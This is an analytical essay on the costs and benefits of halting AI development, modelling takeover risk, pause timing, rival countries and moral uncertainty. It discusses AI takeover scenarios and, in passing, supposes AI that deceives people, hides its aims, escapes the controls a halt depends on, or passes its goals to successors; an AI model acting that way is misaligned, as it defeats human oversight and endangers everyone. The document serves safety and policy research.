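A halt prevents companies from building more capable AI, but the AI they have already built remains, and some of it may be dangerous. Unless the halt is permanent, the postponed risks return when development resumes, and they will be smaller only if someone has used the time to make AI safer.

This is why r, the chance of catastrophe after a timely halt, is above zero. In the reference case r is 40 percent, so Δ, the risk removed, is 35 percentage points instead of the 75 it would be if r were zero. Nobody can measure these chances, so the published figures are either forecasters' judgments or the results of models that take those judgments as inputs.

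### The judgment behind the reference case

The AI Futures Project used the 75 and 40 percent figures in an example of how a government might set a legal limit on risk. The example runs from the Automated Coder milestone, when AI can fully automate coding, to the point when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group supposes that at full speed this takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover.

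Under the alternative, regulated pacing, independent assessors with inside access estimate each company's risk, and the government requires every company to stay below a monthly limit. The group guesses that this could lower the chance of a takeover to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit would average roughly 1 percent a month for each, or about 3 percent combined, which adds up to about 40 percent over 17 months.

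The 40 percent is not an estimate for a halt, because companies would keep developing AI under this system. The limit would also reward them for choosing safer designs and monitoring their models more closely, which a simple stop would not do. The AI Futures Project lists a full pause separately, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. A halt might therefore remove less than 35 points if companies only waited, or more if it lasted longer and researchers used the time well.

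How long a halt could last depends on who takes part. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone. An international agreement could make it last for years, and perhaps decades.

### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts five possible responses to the danger, one more than the title lists, by how much political support they need.

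| Plan | Who supports it | Time or effort for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | 10 years, with heavy investment and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, the length of its lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

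He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The difference of 68 percentage points is almost twice the Δ in the reference case, but a halt alone would not produce it, because Plan A combines ten more years with a great deal of safety research and an end to the race between countries. In a world that otherwise resembled Plan E, hardly anyone would use a ten-year delay to work on safety.

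The plans also apply to different circumstances. Governments would probably agree to Plan A only after seeing strong evidence of danger. That evidence might mean that AI is harder to align than people had hoped, or that researchers have become good at finding the problems. Either would affect the risk whether or not anyone halted.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

A model can separate the effect of time from the effect of safety work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one AI company through the 18-month takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the danger into two kinds:

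- **State hazard** is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation. It builds up with every month that the model runs.
- **Step hazard** is the danger of each advance, because nobody can be sure how a newly trained, stronger model will behave. It builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

Gan compares these risks to the dangers of a mountain climb, where each day spent high up is risky and so is each stretch climbed. A climber who rests halfway avoids the risk of climbing but still faces the risk of being high up.

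Safety research reduces both kinds of danger. In the model, the danger per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where

- F is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained.
- v is the speed at which capability rises.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger.

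The total danger, H, is the sum of λ over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The reference halt lowers that chance from 75 percent to 40 percent, which means H falls from 1.39 to 0.51, a reduction of about 63 percent.

This way of counting is useful for people who think 75 percent is far too high. If the chance without a halt were 25 percent, removing the same 63 percent of the danger would leave about 10 percent, and Δ would be 15 points. If the chance without a halt were 5 percent, Δ would be about 3 points.

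In this model, slowing down can make AI safer only through what researchers learn in the extra time. The slowdown by itself leaves the step hazard the same, because the company still takes every step, and increases the state hazard, because the company spends longer at each level.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan obtains a figure by assuming that the AI Futures Project's 40 percent is the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety research. This implies that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Because the model takes the AI Futures Project's judgments as inputs, it cannot be used to confirm them, only to calculate what else would follow if they were right.

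### When another month helps

Suppose that a company pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. The month reduces the total danger if

m × A > w,

where m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows during the pause, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the models already running. Bostrom's timing model balances similar quantities, but his cost of waiting is the people who die of other causes.

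At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002. A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Later months lower it by less, because less danger is left for new knowledge to reduce. After 12 months, the chance is 40 percent.

The condition fails if existing models are already very dangerous or if researchers learn nothing. In the second case m is zero, so waiting only adds danger, with one exception in Gan's results. Computing power in Gan's model doubles every six months, even during a pause, so a company that resumes later can pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learned anything.

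That result depends on the assumption that a rapid gain in capability is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If unused computing power led to a dangerous jump in capability after a halt, an unproductive pause could increase the risk.

### How late is too late

Capability rises slowly for most of Gan's 18-month takeoff and then very quickly, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. After 12 months, AI has covered only 29 percent of the distance between the two milestones, and it reaches the halfway point at month 15.1. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of that distance, which AI covers in the last 3 months. By the end, a month at the same level of danger would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

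This concentration is an assumption about how danger grows with capability, and nobody has evidence for the exact share. But some concentration is likely if more capable AI is more dangerous and progress accelerates.

A quarter of the total danger comes before month 15, which amounts to a 29 percent chance of catastrophe by then. The next table applies Gan's formula to one-year pauses that begin at different times. During each pause, the company moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. The last three columns apply if no catastrophe has happened by the month the pause begins.

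| Pause begins | Chance that catastrophe has already happened | Chance still to come without a pause | With a pause | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 75% | 15% | 60 points |
| Month 6 | 4% | 74% | 16% | 58 points |
| Month 12 | 15% | 71% | 20% | 51 points |
| Month 15 | 29% | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Month 17 | 52% | 48% | 61% | −13 points |

A halt is "in time" in this model if it begins before month 16.7. A halt at month 15 still removes as much risk as the one in the reference case, but the same halt at month 17 increases the risk. By then the existing models are so dangerous that running them for another year is riskier than finishing the takeoff.

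That surprising result has two causes. The models keep running during the pause, and Gan assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top-expert level, perhaps because an AI still under human control would help align its successors. Someone who doubts that assumption would still want to stop at month 17, and would also want the most dangerous models switched off. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if a company catches a model trying to pass on its own aims to the next generation, slowing down would probably help, but withdrawing the model matters most.

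The group also thinks that time late in the takeoff is worth more, because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this by letting research become three times as productive by the end. The best time to begin a one-year pause is still the start. If half of what researchers learn at the start also becomes useless by the end, the best time moves to month 9.2, but pausing then removes only 3 more points of risk than pausing at the start. In this model, delaying the pause to wait for better AI therefore reduces risk only slightly at best, and can raise it a lot if the delay is too long.

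In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to greatly accelerate AI research in 2027 and thinks superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows development. In many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or very aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano also thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

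If progress follows Gan's curve, unmistakable signs of a runaway may appear only in the last few months. That is a reason to act earlier, at a lower probability of a runaway, when a halt removes more risk.

### What companies do with the time

A one-year pause can remove very different amounts of risk. In the next table, every pause begins at the start of the takeoff and lasts 12 months, and the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent.

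| Use of computing power | Chance of catastrophe | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers during the pause | 57% | 18 points |
| 5 percent goes to safety research, as before | 40% | 35 points |
| Capability research gives up its share to safety research during the pause | 15% | 60 points |
| All of it goes to safety research during the pause, and all that development does not need goes there afterwards | 2% | 73 points |

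The top row shows the pause that is simplest to enforce, because inspectors only have to check that companies are serving customers. Researchers can still study the models in use, which Gan assumes provides half of normal safety progress. Δ is then about half its value in the reference case.

The bottom row shows one of Gan's own policies, in which the company does only safety research for 12 months and then goes through the original 18-month takeoff. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so an eighth of it produces the research pace that once took half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers receive nothing for the full 30 months.

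If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's fitted figure, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Δ is therefore 67 percentage points. Customers would lose about 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

A gentler version also leaves 8 percent, but only if safety research is as productive as the fitted figure implies. The company does only safety research for 7.5 months, then divides its computing power among development, safety and customers. Customers lose only 4 percent of the five-year value. These losses do not include deaths from delayed cures or the other harms of a halt.

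Moving all computing power into safety research multiplies that field's share by 20, but because of diminishing returns, learning becomes only 2.7 times as fast. Even that estimate may be too optimistic if safety research depends mostly on a small number of skilled people.

### If safety research works less well

The productivity of safety research matters more than almost anything else in the model. The following figures hold the chance of catastrophe without a pause at 75 percent. A pause that moves capability research's computing power into safety research lowers that chance to 15 percent, so Δ is 60 points. If safety research were half as productive, the same pause would leave a 38 percent chance, and Δ would fall to 37 points. If it were a quarter as productive, the pause would leave a 56 percent chance, and Δ would be only 19 points.

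Also, some of what researchers learn from today's models may not apply to much more capable ones. If half of their knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the pause would remove 44 points of risk instead of 60.

Gan also asks how productive the research must be for a government to keep promises to limit the three companies' combined risk to about 5 percent a month and to delay development by no more than a year so that China does not overtake.

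- Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times.
- With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
- Reaching the limit therefore takes at least 17 months.

The takeoff and the delay together allow 30 months, which is enough. But if the productivity of safety research were less than 57 percent of the fitted figure, no plan could keep both promises. In Gan's simulations of a company that slows down just enough to stay within the limit, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive.

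A government that discovers halfway through a halt that research is going badly would have to accept more danger, a longer halt or the loss of its lead. Δ is therefore very uncertain at the start of a halt, even for people who agree on how dangerous it would be to carry on.

### When a rival keeps going

A halt in one country leaves the danger from everyone else. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a second country in its model, six months behind the leader, that makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and builds up safety knowledge half as fast. If the leader stops, the second country catches up in 12 months. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, because either could cause one.

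| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

With the faster takeoff, a two-year mutual pause removes 73 percentage points of risk and a three-year pause removes 78. The third year adds only 5 points, but it cuts the remaining risk by about two thirds.

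The pauses leave more risk when the takeoff is slower. A six-month lag is a smaller part of a 36-month takeoff, so the second country gets further into the dangerous levels before the leader finishes, and its weaker safety research matters more. Of the 10.3 percent risk that remains after a three-year pause, 8.9 points come from the second country. If an agreement required both countries to do equally good safety research, the remaining risk would be 1.5 percent.

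All the figures in the table hold only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. This assumption matters more than the speed of the takeoff. If the second country's takeoff also runs to completion, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent in a race, so Δ is 20 points instead of 73. If the leader pauses alone, the chance is 94 percent and Δ is only 5 points.

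The assumption seems unlikely to hold exactly. The leader's advanced AI might protect people from a rival's AI, but only if the leader could control it and was willing to interfere in the other country. The true values may lie between the two sets of figures.

A one-sided slowdown could even increase the total risk under some rules. Gan simulates a monthly risk limit much like the one the AI Futures Project proposed. The limit lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent. This happens because the leader slows down most in the late stages, which lets the second country catch up while AI is most dangerous.

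The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent in the reference case for a system of risk limits, but Gan fits it to a simple pause. When Gan's model simulates a risk limit directly, the limit removes much less danger. The AI Futures Project's judgment could still be right, because good assessors would do more than slow companies down, but we can infer little from the figure about any particular policy.

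The mutual pauses also have to last, but growing computing power makes secret development faster as a pause goes on. A country that cheated at the start would take 12 months to catch up with the leader, while one that cheated after two years of compliance would take less than six. The other side would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring.

In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, because that monitoring then costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. The pauses behind the 6.7 and 2.3 percent figures are longer than that. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to almost 32 months. Gan chose the values the two governments place on winning and cooperating, so these limits are illustrations, not forecasts.

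### Would a year or two be enough?

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them.

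Amodei goes further in his November essay, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland was replying to this claim when he called for many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

Amodei's September claim and Lifland's reply can both be true. A halt that cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent would reduce it greatly, but 15 percent is not very small. Lifland's group thought regulated pacing could lower the risk to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of a rival only about a year from catching up.

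In Gan's model, getting the final AI model's danger down to about 5 percent a month takes at least 17 months of nothing but safety research. The same formula gives 34 months for a limit of 0.1 percent a month, and more than five and a half years if research is also half as productive as the fitted figure. At that productivity, Lifland's "many years" looks right even if one accepts the rest of Gan's model.

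The dispute matters less for deciding whether to start a halt than for deciding when to end it. If a halt cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, Δ is 60 points. Many more years of work that brought the risk down to 1 percent would add only 14 points, which would hardly change the probability at which a halt becomes worthwhile. But once the risk is down to 15 percent, those further years would remove almost all of what remains.

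Amodei and Lifland would disagree about starting a halt if one of them thought that a halt of a year or two would achieve almost nothing, but neither says this. Someone who thinks alignment needs a breakthrough that nobody can schedule might believe it. For that person, Δ would be small for any short halt, however dangerous AI is.

### How much time the current proposals buy

Amodei has proposed that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, in addition to its six-week training delay. Two groups have estimated how long these measures would delay more capable AI.

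| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all office work | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | No estimate |

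The two estimates agree well, but they are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of the takeoff. Lifland also assumes that companies apply the waiting periods throughout the takeoff, and that they apply the longer one to every small improvement.

A waiting period delays superintelligence by a little more than its own length. It slows the research behind each new generation, but researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Delaying a training run has even less effect while the rest of the research continues.

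Gould and Bostock conclude that these measures would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. By Gan's formula, a 126-day pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 62 percent, a 37-day pause to about 71 percent, and a pause of two or three days by about a quarter of a percentage point. A waiting period would probably reduce the risk less than a pause of the same length. In Gan's two-country model, requiring companies to use older models for research lowers the danger from the leader's AI only from 75 to 68 percent, and raises the total risk if the other country keeps racing.

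Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei instead compares the six-week training delay with the gap between leading American companies. He calls the delay "very substantial" because those companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Since Anthropic's competitors can keep training, this comparison is a poor measure of how much time everyone else gains, though it is a fair measure of what Anthropic is giving up.

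The training delay was also meant to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. One reader of the passage added that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. In Gan's model, a shift of that kind can matter more than the delay. A year's pause reduces risk by 18 points if all the computing power serves customers, and by 60 if capability research's share goes to safety instead.

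## How each choice moves the threshold

In the reference case, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of a runaway is above 0.034 percent. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their reference values. The last column gives the size of each change in powers of ten, so a tenfold change counts as 1 and a hundredfold change as 2.

| Choice | Action threshold | Compared with the reference case | Powers of ten |
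|---|---|---|---|
| Count 10^14 future lives | 3 in 100 million | 12,000 times lower | 4.1 |
| The catastrophe does 16 trillion dollars of damage | 18% | 520 times higher | 2.7 |
| It kills 1 percent of people | 3.4% | 100 times higher | 2.0 |
| Count the lives lost to a one-year delay as the cost | 2.1% | 62 times higher | 1.8 |
| A halt removes 1 point of risk | 1.2% | 35 times higher | 1.5 |
| Each life is worth 10 million dollars | 0.0034% | 10 times lower | 1.0 |
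| The catastrophe kills half of humanity | 0.07% | 2 times higher | 0.3 |
| A halt removes 67 points of risk | 0.018% | 1.9 times lower | 0.3 |

The 16 trillion dollars is an estimate of what Covid cost the United States, and 10 million dollars is the usual American value of a statistical life. The 67 points are close to the 68-point gap between the best and worst of Greenblatt's plans for managing takeover risk. A halt might remove only 1 point if researchers learned almost nothing during it.

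Counting future people changes the threshold more than any other choice. The other thresholds in the table range from 0.0034 percent to 18 percent, a factor of about 5,200, while counting 10^14 future lives changes the threshold by a factor of 12,000 on its own. Counting 10^24 future lives would change it by a factor of about 10^14.

Better halts can lower the threshold only a little. An unhalted runaway has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so even a perfect halt would remove only 75 percentage points and lower the threshold to 0.016 percent. But a halt could remove almost none of that risk, so a smaller Δ can raise the threshold without limit. For someone who counts only people now alive, changing the number of deaths can only raise the threshold, because the reference case already assumes that everyone dies. Most other plausible corrections would also raise it for that person.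 The main exception is the price of a life, which is somewhat low in the reference case, so correcting it would lower the threshold.

### Changing several choices together

Analysts often draw a table like this as a tornado diagram, with one bar for each input and the longest bar at the top. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles on investments that a company can delay, expand or abandon, and found that most relied on changing one input at a time. They warn that this method misses the joint effects of inputs, even in a model as simple as quantity times price.

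The threshold formula also multiplies its inputs, so the effects of two changes usually multiply. A catastrophe that kills 1 percent of people gives a threshold of 3.4 percent, and a halt that removes only 1 point of risk gives 1.2 percent. Together, they give a threshold of 120 percent, so a halt is not worthwhile even when everyone knows a runaway is under way. The next table varies the damage and the risk removed together.

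| Damage | Halt removes 1 point | 35 points | 67 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trillion dollars | Never worthwhile | 18% | 9.3% |
| 1 percent of people die | Never worthwhile | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Half of people die | 2.4% | 0.07% | 0.036% |
| Everyone alive dies | 1.2% | 0.034% | 0.018% |
| 10^14 future lives are lost | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 100 million | 1.5 in 100 million |

Some of these effects do not simply multiply together. For example, a higher price per life normally lowers the threshold, but it makes almost no difference when the main harm from a halt is the deaths of people waiting for cures.

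The ranking also depends on how widely each input varies. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend varying all the inputs at once and measuring how much of the variation in the result comes from each. Suppose the catastrophe kills between 1 and 100 percent of people, a halt removes between 1 and 67 percentage points of risk, and a life is worth between 1 million and 2.7 million dollars. Suppose also that the three inputs are independent and that each is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale. The number of deaths then accounts for 53 percent of the variance in the threshold's logarithm, the risk removed for 44 percent, and the value of a life for less than 3 percent.

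If the price put on a life could be anything from Burundi's 45,000 dollars to the 14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses, it would account for 46 percent and be the most important of the three choices. So only someone who doubts that a world-average price should apply to everyone needs to worry about the price.

### When the worst disasters are the hardest to prevent

The calculation above treats the damage and the risk removed as independent, but they may not be. Suppose half of all runaway catastrophes would kill everyone, and a halt would remove only 5 points of risk in those cases. Suppose also that the other half would kill 1 percent of people, and a halt would remove 65 points of risk in those cases.

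The average risk removed is 35 points, as in the reference case, and the average damage is about 4.2 quadrillion dollars. Multiplying these averages gives 1,467 trillion dollars saved by a halt, and a threshold of 0.07 percent. But a halt would really save

0.5 × 0.05 × 8,300 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 83 ≈ 234 trillion dollars,

which gives a threshold of 0.43 percent, about six times higher. The averages mislead because they apply the typical success of a halt to the extinction cases, where it does much worse.

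The general rule is

average of (Δ × D) = (average Δ) × (average D) + covariance of Δ and D.

The covariance is about −1,233 trillion dollars here, and it is negative because the larger losses are harder to prevent. If a halt instead removed 65 points of risk in the extinction cases and 5 points in the others, the covariance would be positive. The averages would be the same, but the threshold would be 0.037 percent.

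Savage (2002) calls this kind of mistake the "flaw of averages" and illustrates it with a statistician who drowns crossing a river that is three feet deep on average. Averaging thresholds misleads whether the uncertainty is about Δ or the damage. If everyone would die and a halt is equally likely to remove 3 or 67 points of risk, the correct threshold is 0.034 percent, but the average of the two thresholds is 0.21 percent.

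The worst disasters could be harder or easier to prevent than smaller ones. An AI that could kill everyone would probably also be better at hiding its aims and escaping the controls that a halt depends on, which would make the covariance negative. But a smaller disaster might come from models that already exist, for example if people used a published model to help them start an engineered pandemic. A halt would leave those models running but would stop companies from building the more capable ones that could cause extinction, which would make the covariance positive.

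A decision-maker should therefore estimate separately how much a halt would help against each kind of disaster. Even in the example where a halt does little against extinction, 88 percent of what it saves comes from the extinction cases. An error in the 5 points for extinction therefore matters far more than an error of the same size in the 65.

### Weighing moral views that disagree

Uncertainty about whether future people count is harder to handle, because no evidence about AI can settle it. Consider someone who gives a 90 percent chance to the view that only people now alive matter and a 10 percent chance to the view that all 10^14 future lives matter too. If they treat this like any other uncertainty, the expected loss is

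0.9 × 8.3 billion + 0.1 × 10^14 ≈ 10^13 lives.

More than 99.9 percent of that comes from the view they consider unlikely. Their threshold is about 3 in 10 million, roughly 1,200 times lower than the 0.034 percent it would be if they were sure that only the living count. To raise the threshold to even half of 0.034 percent, they would have to lower their credence in the longtermist view to about 1 in 12,000.

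Philosophers call this approach maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends it at book length. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that it lets the total view outweigh most of its rivals when enough future people are at stake. In the paper's example, everyone alive gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with 7 billion people a century, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Under this approach, someone almost sure of the person-affecting view should then make the sacrifice if they give the total view more than about a 1 percent chance.

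In the reference case, both views favour a halt if the chance of a runaway is above 0.034 percent, and neither does if it is below 3 in 100 million. The two views disagree when the chance is between those figures.

The two views disagree over a wider range if a halt also leads to deaths. Suppose the chance of a runaway is 1 percent and AI would otherwise have saved the 62 million people who die during a one-year halt. The halt would save 29 million people now alive on average, 33 million fewer than would die because of it. On the view that counts 10^14 future lives, it would save about 350 billion. Someone who weights each result by the chance that its view is right, then adds the two, would halt if they gave the second view more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

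Credence in the longtermist view can also raise the threshold. If a halt itself adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, someone who gives that view only a 10 percent chance has almost the same threshold as a committed longtermist, 0.29 percent.

Greaves and Ord consider whether this kind of overpowering shows that the method is wrong. They compare it with Pascal's mugging, an example of fanaticism in which someone hands over their wallet because an unarmed stranger promises to use secret powers to give them an enormous reward. They think guarding against extinction is more like insuring a house, because an honest inquirer should probably give the total view at least a 1 percent chance. This is a good answer about the moral credence, but a weaker defence of a threshold of 3 in 10 million, because the probability of a runaway is then tiny as well.

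### Whether the values can be added

Adding up values in this way requires a common unit, and many philosophers doubt that moral theories have one. A theory can imply that one loss is twice as bad as another, but it usually doesn't imply how bad that loss is compared with a loss on a rival theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to converting between currencies without an exchange rate.

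Greaves and Ord give an example with two populations. One has 4 people with an average well-being of 50, and the other has 16 people with an average of 25. The first is better by 25 on the view that average well-being matters, and the second is better by 200 on the view that the total matters. Someone who finds the views equally likely and adds the numbers would choose the larger population. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million doesn't change how that view ranks populations, and the sum then favours the smaller one.

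The objection is less serious for the two views in the reference case. They agree on the value of saving someone already alive and disagree only about who else counts, so it is natural to give a present life the same value on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this the common ground approach and notes that it works for few pairs of theories. For example, it offers no obvious way to compare either view with a theory that simply forbids exposing people to a risk of death without their consent.

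Someone could still reject the natural scale and think that if only present people matter, each of them matters much more. If a present life counted about 1,340 times as much on that view as on the other, each view would contribute half of the expected damage for the person with 90 and 10 percent credences. The trillion-dollar cost would also count for more, because it falls on people now alive, and the threshold would be about 0.017 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on an exchange rate between the two views that no experiment could measure.

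### Following the favoured view

The simplest way to avoid exchange rates is to act on whichever moral view seems most likely. The person in the example would then count only people now alive and halt at 0.034 percent.

This approach leaves out how much is at stake on the other view. Its result also depends on how people divide up moral views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) illustrates this problem with varieties of utilitarianism. Suppose the 90 percent is split equally between ten versions of the view that only present people matter, which differ slightly in how they value extra years of life. Each version has a 9 percent chance, so the longtermist view becomes the favourite, with 10 percent. The threshold falls from 0.034 percent to 3 in 100 million, although the person is still 90 percent sure that future people do not count.

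Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this, because all ten versions would count against a halt at low probabilities. However, it still gives a slight moral mistake the same weight as an enormous one.

Gustafsson once defended following the favoured view but now rejects it, because it can lead to plans that are worse by every theory a person believes possible. Suppose someone finds two theories equally likely and expects news that will raise one of them to 60 percent. Whichever theory the news supports, they will then have to choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. Following the favourite means always taking the risk. If the first theory is true, the news has a 60 percent chance of supporting it, so the risky plan is worth

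0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

on average, which is less than 4. The same is true if the second theory is correct.

A decision-maker who expects to hear new moral arguments during a long series of warnings could make this mistake. They might halt after one argument and resume after the next, and end up with a policy that is worse under both moral views than not switching.

### Giving each view an equal say

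Another approach is to rescale the theories so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, recommend giving each theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread across the available options, so that equally probable theories have equal influence on decisions.

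They argue for this with the example of a person who is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism but gives a 0.0001 percent chance to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. Equalising the variance prevents such an unlikely theory from outweighing the other.

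The effect on a halt depends on which options people include. If they compare only halting and not halting, the two views have equally large stakes by construction, so the view with more than half of the credence always wins. The threshold is again 0.034 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance across all the decisions a person might face, because some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. Equalising it only across the options in a single decision can also lead to recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A.

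With the broader version, the threshold depends on how much is at stake, on each view, in everything else people do. Greaves and Ord conclude that with methods like this "all bets are off". If the rescaling happened to make extinction equally bad on both views, the threshold would be about 0.031 percent. But a longtermist might think that hardly any other decision affects the far future. A halt would then count for more on that view, and the threshold would be lower.

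Giving theories equal influence also needs a justification. Having too little say is unfair to a voter but not to a theory, and if one theory really implies that more is at stake, scaling down its numbers may misrepresent it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence bears on how theories actually compare. Gustafsson adds that variance normalisation can recommend plans that are worse according to every theory.

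### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain before they vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. Even a small group therefore has votes worth bargaining for. The option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery picking something almost nobody wanted.

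In the example, 90 delegates speak for people now alive and 10 for the longtermist view. Suppose the chance of a runaway is 0.001 percent. The majority opposes a halt because it would cost people now alive about 970 billion dollars more than it saved them, while the minority strongly favours it. If nobody compromises, the delegates expect a 10 percent chance of a halt, which the majority counts as an expected loss of about 97 billion dollars.

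Both sides would prefer a measure that cost less than about a tenth as much as a halt and removed more than a tenth as much risk. For example, they could agree to slow development at a cost of 50 billion dollars, removing 5 points of risk instead of the 35 that a halt would remove. If no such measure exists, the minority could offer its votes on other questions, such as health spending, in return for a halt. If that fails, the majority wins and the threshold stays at 0.034 percent.

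This fits the way many people think about compromise, and a theory cannot gain more delegates by implying that everything is urgent. But a parliament that considers one decision at a time can make inconsistent choices. If three equally likely theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Delegates can avoid this by settling every future decision together, but nobody could work out what they would agree on.

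Philosophers have also modelled moral uncertainty as bargaining without a vote. In the working paper version of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively preferred the latter. In the published article, they leave open whether bargaining is better than a version of expected choiceworthiness that uses each theory's structure to set the exchange rates between theories, as variance normalisation does.

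A person can also be unsure which of these methods is right, and then needs another method to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think this regress defeats the whole project, while others have shown that the methods can eventually converge on the same choice under fairly strong assumptions. At the reference cost, both moral views favour a halt when the chance of a runaway is well above 0.034 percent and the halt adds no existential risk of its own, so the methods agree in that case.
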